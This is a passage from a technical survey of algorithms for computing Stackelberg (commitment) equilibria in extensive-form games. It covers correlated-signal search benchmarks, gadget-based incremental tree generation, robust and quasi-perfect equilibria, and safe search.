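In the example, the first program gives the leader 1.5 and recommends both *A* and *B*. If the leader must always recommend *A*, he gets 0, because *A* has to give the follower at least 2. If he must always recommend *B*, he gets 1, which is the ordinary optimum.

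For games with chance moves, the search adds equations that prevent the leader from using chance results he has not seen. The program may still allow invalid solutions, but its value is an upper bound, and the bound is exact once the recommendations are consistent.

Čermák and colleagues also tried two versions that add binary variables only where recommendations conflict, either at one information set at a time or at all of them at once. They compared all three with the 2015 program on 844 random games with between 300,000 and 3 million follower plans:

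| Method | Solved within 1 second | Solved within 30 seconds | Slowest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 program | 2 | 151 | 2.5 hours |
| Branches, no binary variables | 583 | 828 | 13 minutes |
| Binary variables at one information set at a time | 483 | 834 | 2.4 minutes |
| Binary variables at all conflicting sets | 529 | 839 | 57 seconds |

Pure branching is fastest when few recommendations conflict, while adding many binary variables at once protects against bad cases. On the six-step patrol game, the new methods took around three hours, only about four times faster than the old one. The patrols give the leader many sequences and the follower has few, so a program quadratic in the size of the tree has less of an advantage over a linear one with few binary variables.

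The search can still take exponential time. Letchford and colleagues showed in 2012 that the leader's payoff can be far higher with signals than without them, so the first bound can be of little use.

### Building only part of the tree

Zero-sum solvers can save memory by starting with a few sequences and adding best responses. This does not carry over directly to commitment, because the leader may need to threaten a move that he never expects to make. In *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld first tried adding the leader sequences that looked promising according to the dual of the current linear program. On a small example, this rebuilt the entire tree, even though the part it started with already contained an optimal solution.

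Their 2018 algorithm instead replaces whole subtrees with gadgets, each a single leader decision that leads straight to leaves of the subtree. A gadget includes only leaves on the upper boundary of the payoff pairs, which give the leader the most for what they give the follower. The leader can pick any of these leaves without the follower's cooperation, so he has more power than in the original game, and the value of the smaller game is an upper bound on his payoff. The algorithm expands each gadget that the current solution reaches, and stops when the solution reaches none.

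To keep the bound valid, the algorithm must also expand any other gadget that hides part of a follower information set already in the smaller game. A faster heuristic skips this step, and it can miss the best commitment. In one example, the leader goes left or right and the follower then chooses between two moves without seeing his choice:

| | Follower's first move | Follower's second move |
|---|---|---|
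| Left | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If he mixes left and right equally, both her moves give her 1/2. She breaks the tie in his favor and he gets 5. The heuristic expands only the left side, where the follower prefers her second move, and stops with a payoff of 1. (The full example gives the leader further moves, which do not change the result.)

Černý and colleagues tested the heuristic on a security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of computers in a network. With five rounds, the tree has about 11 million nodes. They also reduced the number of leaves in the gadgets and subtracted a penalty from the leader's payoffs there, so that the solution would use gadgets less often. When players learned their scores after each round, small penalties gave a median error of zero with linear programs less than one-eighth of the full size. On one network, the largest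 penalty cut the program to 2.8% of full size, with a median loss of 6.38% of the leader's optimal payoff.

Shrinking the program did not always make the algorithm much faster. On the same network, when players learned nothing about their success, the program shrank to 3.3% of its full size and the median error was 1.75%, but the algorithm expanded only a few gadgets per round, so it had to solve many programs.

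### When the model or the follower is wrong

The best commitment often makes the follower exactly indifferent, so a slight mistake about her payoffs can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In the two-by-two game from the previous section, the leader tosses a fair coin between Up and Down and gets 3.5. If Up and Left give the follower 1.1 instead of 1, she switches to Left and he gets only 1.5. If he knows her payoff could be between 1 and 1.1, he can play Up with probability 10/21 and guarantee about 3.48.

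*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017), by Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, extends this idea to game trees. It gives a mixed-integer program for a leader who knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs. Another version covers a follower who looks only a limited number of moves ahead.

A follower may also make a mistake. In the game with *A* and *B*, the leader's best commitment without signals gets her to play *B*. His play after *A* doesn't affect her choice, because she gets at most 2 from *A* and 3 from *B*. If she plays *A* by accident, he could get 4, but a solver may return a strategy that gets him 0. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) takes the refinement that corrects this problem in Nash equilibria and applies it to commitments.

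Since 2021, researchers have also adapted methods from large zero-sum games. Poker programs improve a rough strategy during play by solving the part of the game that remains, but a leader who does this can undermine his own commitment. In the example, once the follower has gone in, the leader's best commitment for the rest of the game is to steer her to *A*, which gives him 2 and her 1. If she foresees this, she stays out, and he gets 0. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) avoids the problem by adding limits on the follower's payoff in the remaining game, which here must be at least 2. The leader then provably does no worse than with the original rough strategy.

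Ling, Kolter and Fang later trained neural networks for perfect-information games with signals to estimate the boundary of the set of payoff pairs at each node. A single number per node is enough in a zero-sum game, but here it would not show how much of its own payoff the leader must give up to offer the follower more.

Other work has looked for more cases that are tractable. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) cites a polynomial-time result by Černý and colleagues for players whose strategies are simple automata of bounded size. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) gives an algorithm for a class of general-sum trees with hidden information, in which the leader repeatedly acts on reports from a follower who may lie about what she sees. The algorithm uses a linear program that grows quickly with the number of rounds, so it is efficient only when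 that number is fixed.
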